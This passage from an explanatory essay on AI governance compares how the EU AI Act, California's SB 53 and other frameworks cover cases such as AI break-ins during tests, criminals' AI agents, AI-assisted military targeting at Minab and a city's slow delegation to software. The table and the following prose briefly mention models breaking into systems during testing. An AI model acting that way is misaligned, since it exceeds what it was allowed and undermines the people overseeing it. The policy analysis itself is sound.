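| Break-ins during tests | Inside | Inside | Inside | Disputed | Inside | Disputed | Disputed | Inside |
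| Criminals' AI agents | Disputed | Disputed | Inside | Inside | Inside | Disputed | Outside | Inside |
| Minab school | Inside | Outside | Disputed | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Slow delegation | Outside | Disputed | Disputed | Outside | Disputed | Outside | Outside | Disputed |

More definitions cover the two hacking cases than any of the others. Each happened in a known period and involved capable models, and hacking is a danger that ethicists, engineers, spies and people who fear a takeover can all recognise. But this overlap has limited legal force. The International AI Safety Report binds nobody, and the British institute can't compel a company to do anything. Only the EU law and SB 53 columns bind companies, and those are the two where it is disputed whether the break-ins count. Anthropic may therefore have had no duty under either law to disclose them.

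None of the six cases is clearly inside SB 53, which legislators wrote for disasters that haven't happened yet.

By contrast, only one of the four frameworks covers the hiring case, but it is a law with detailed duties. From 2028, it will give an applicant in Paris more protection than three or four non-binding reports that mention bias would.

Meanwhile, much of the legal response to AI harms uses older law. Garcia relied on product liability, Mobley on civil rights statutes, and the UN mission on the law of war, and none of them needed a definition of AI safety. But cases under these laws depend on evidence that companies and armed forces hold.

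### Why military uses fall outside

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy doesn't cover national defence. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the statement from the 2025 Paris summit applied only to civil uses.

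A critic of the Minab strike could use the word "lawful" to argue that California's law covers the strike, since the UN mission believes it was a war crime. But she would also have to show that a frontier model contributed materially to the deaths and acted without meaningful human oversight. That would be hard, because even in the harshest accounts a person approved the strike.

The EU's exemption has a constitutional reason, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its legislators also reasoned that the law of war is better suited to governing lethal force. That is reasonable, because weapons are meant to hurt people, and a hospital's limit on expected injuries makes no sense for them. Governments also have less creditable reasons. They don't want foreign inspectors looking at their weapons, and fewer countries would sign a treaty that covered weapons.

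The law of war doesn't fill the gap. It requires commanders to take feasible precautions before a particular attack, but it doesn't require a software company to show how often its product recommends the wrong building. Many states have to review the legality of new weapons before using them, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only advises the people who choose targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons is similarly limited, since Maven recommends targets but doesn't fire at them.

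Speed makes this gap more serious. The number of targets struck in Iran reached 13,000 after a month. If one recommendation in 1,000 had been wrong, a hypothetical rate, 13 strikes would have hit the wrong place. A slower campaign with the same error rate would have made fewer mistakes and left more time to notice them. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target.

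Engineering methods could help here even if people disagree about when war is justified. An army could set a limit on mistaken strikes, record how old each piece of intelligence is, and stop using a system that exceeds the limit. In his commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson complains that after grave harm to civilians, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing such harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it, "so they don't get them". Amnesty International UK wants investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step before the Minab strike, and to publish the results.

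General-purpose models also make the exemption harder to apply. It is easy to apply to a missile guidance program, which has no civilian use, but Claude helps both office workers and intelligence officers. EU law can require a developer to assess such a model before anyone uses it, but doesn't cover the model's use in a military operation.

### Why slow change falls outside

Most rules don't cover the city's delegation of its decisions either, though in this case nobody has asked for an exemption. Safety rules generally start from a product, an incident or a person with a duty, and slow delegation involves none of these in a useful form. A regulator could inspect all 640 systems, including the one that places children in care, and find every one excellent, because the problem is that the city can't manage without them.

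SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the city lost control gradually, so there is no date to report either. No single department is to blame, since each gave up only a few decisions and improved its service by doing so. An official who objected to the next system would be asking residents to accept more mistakes now in return for a benefit that she couldn't measure.

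Critics of a wide definition fairly object that a safety agency with power over every kind of dependence would have power over nearly everything. Societies have always delegated work. Few people can grow their own food or repair their own car, and most don't regard this as a catastrophe. But a person who can't repair a car can usually find a human mechanic, and mechanics vote and need customers. It would be reasonable to worry more about a service that no human could go back to providing.

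A city could test this by running its benefits office without the software for one week a year and counting how many claims its staff can still decide. None of the four frameworks in the table requires such a test.
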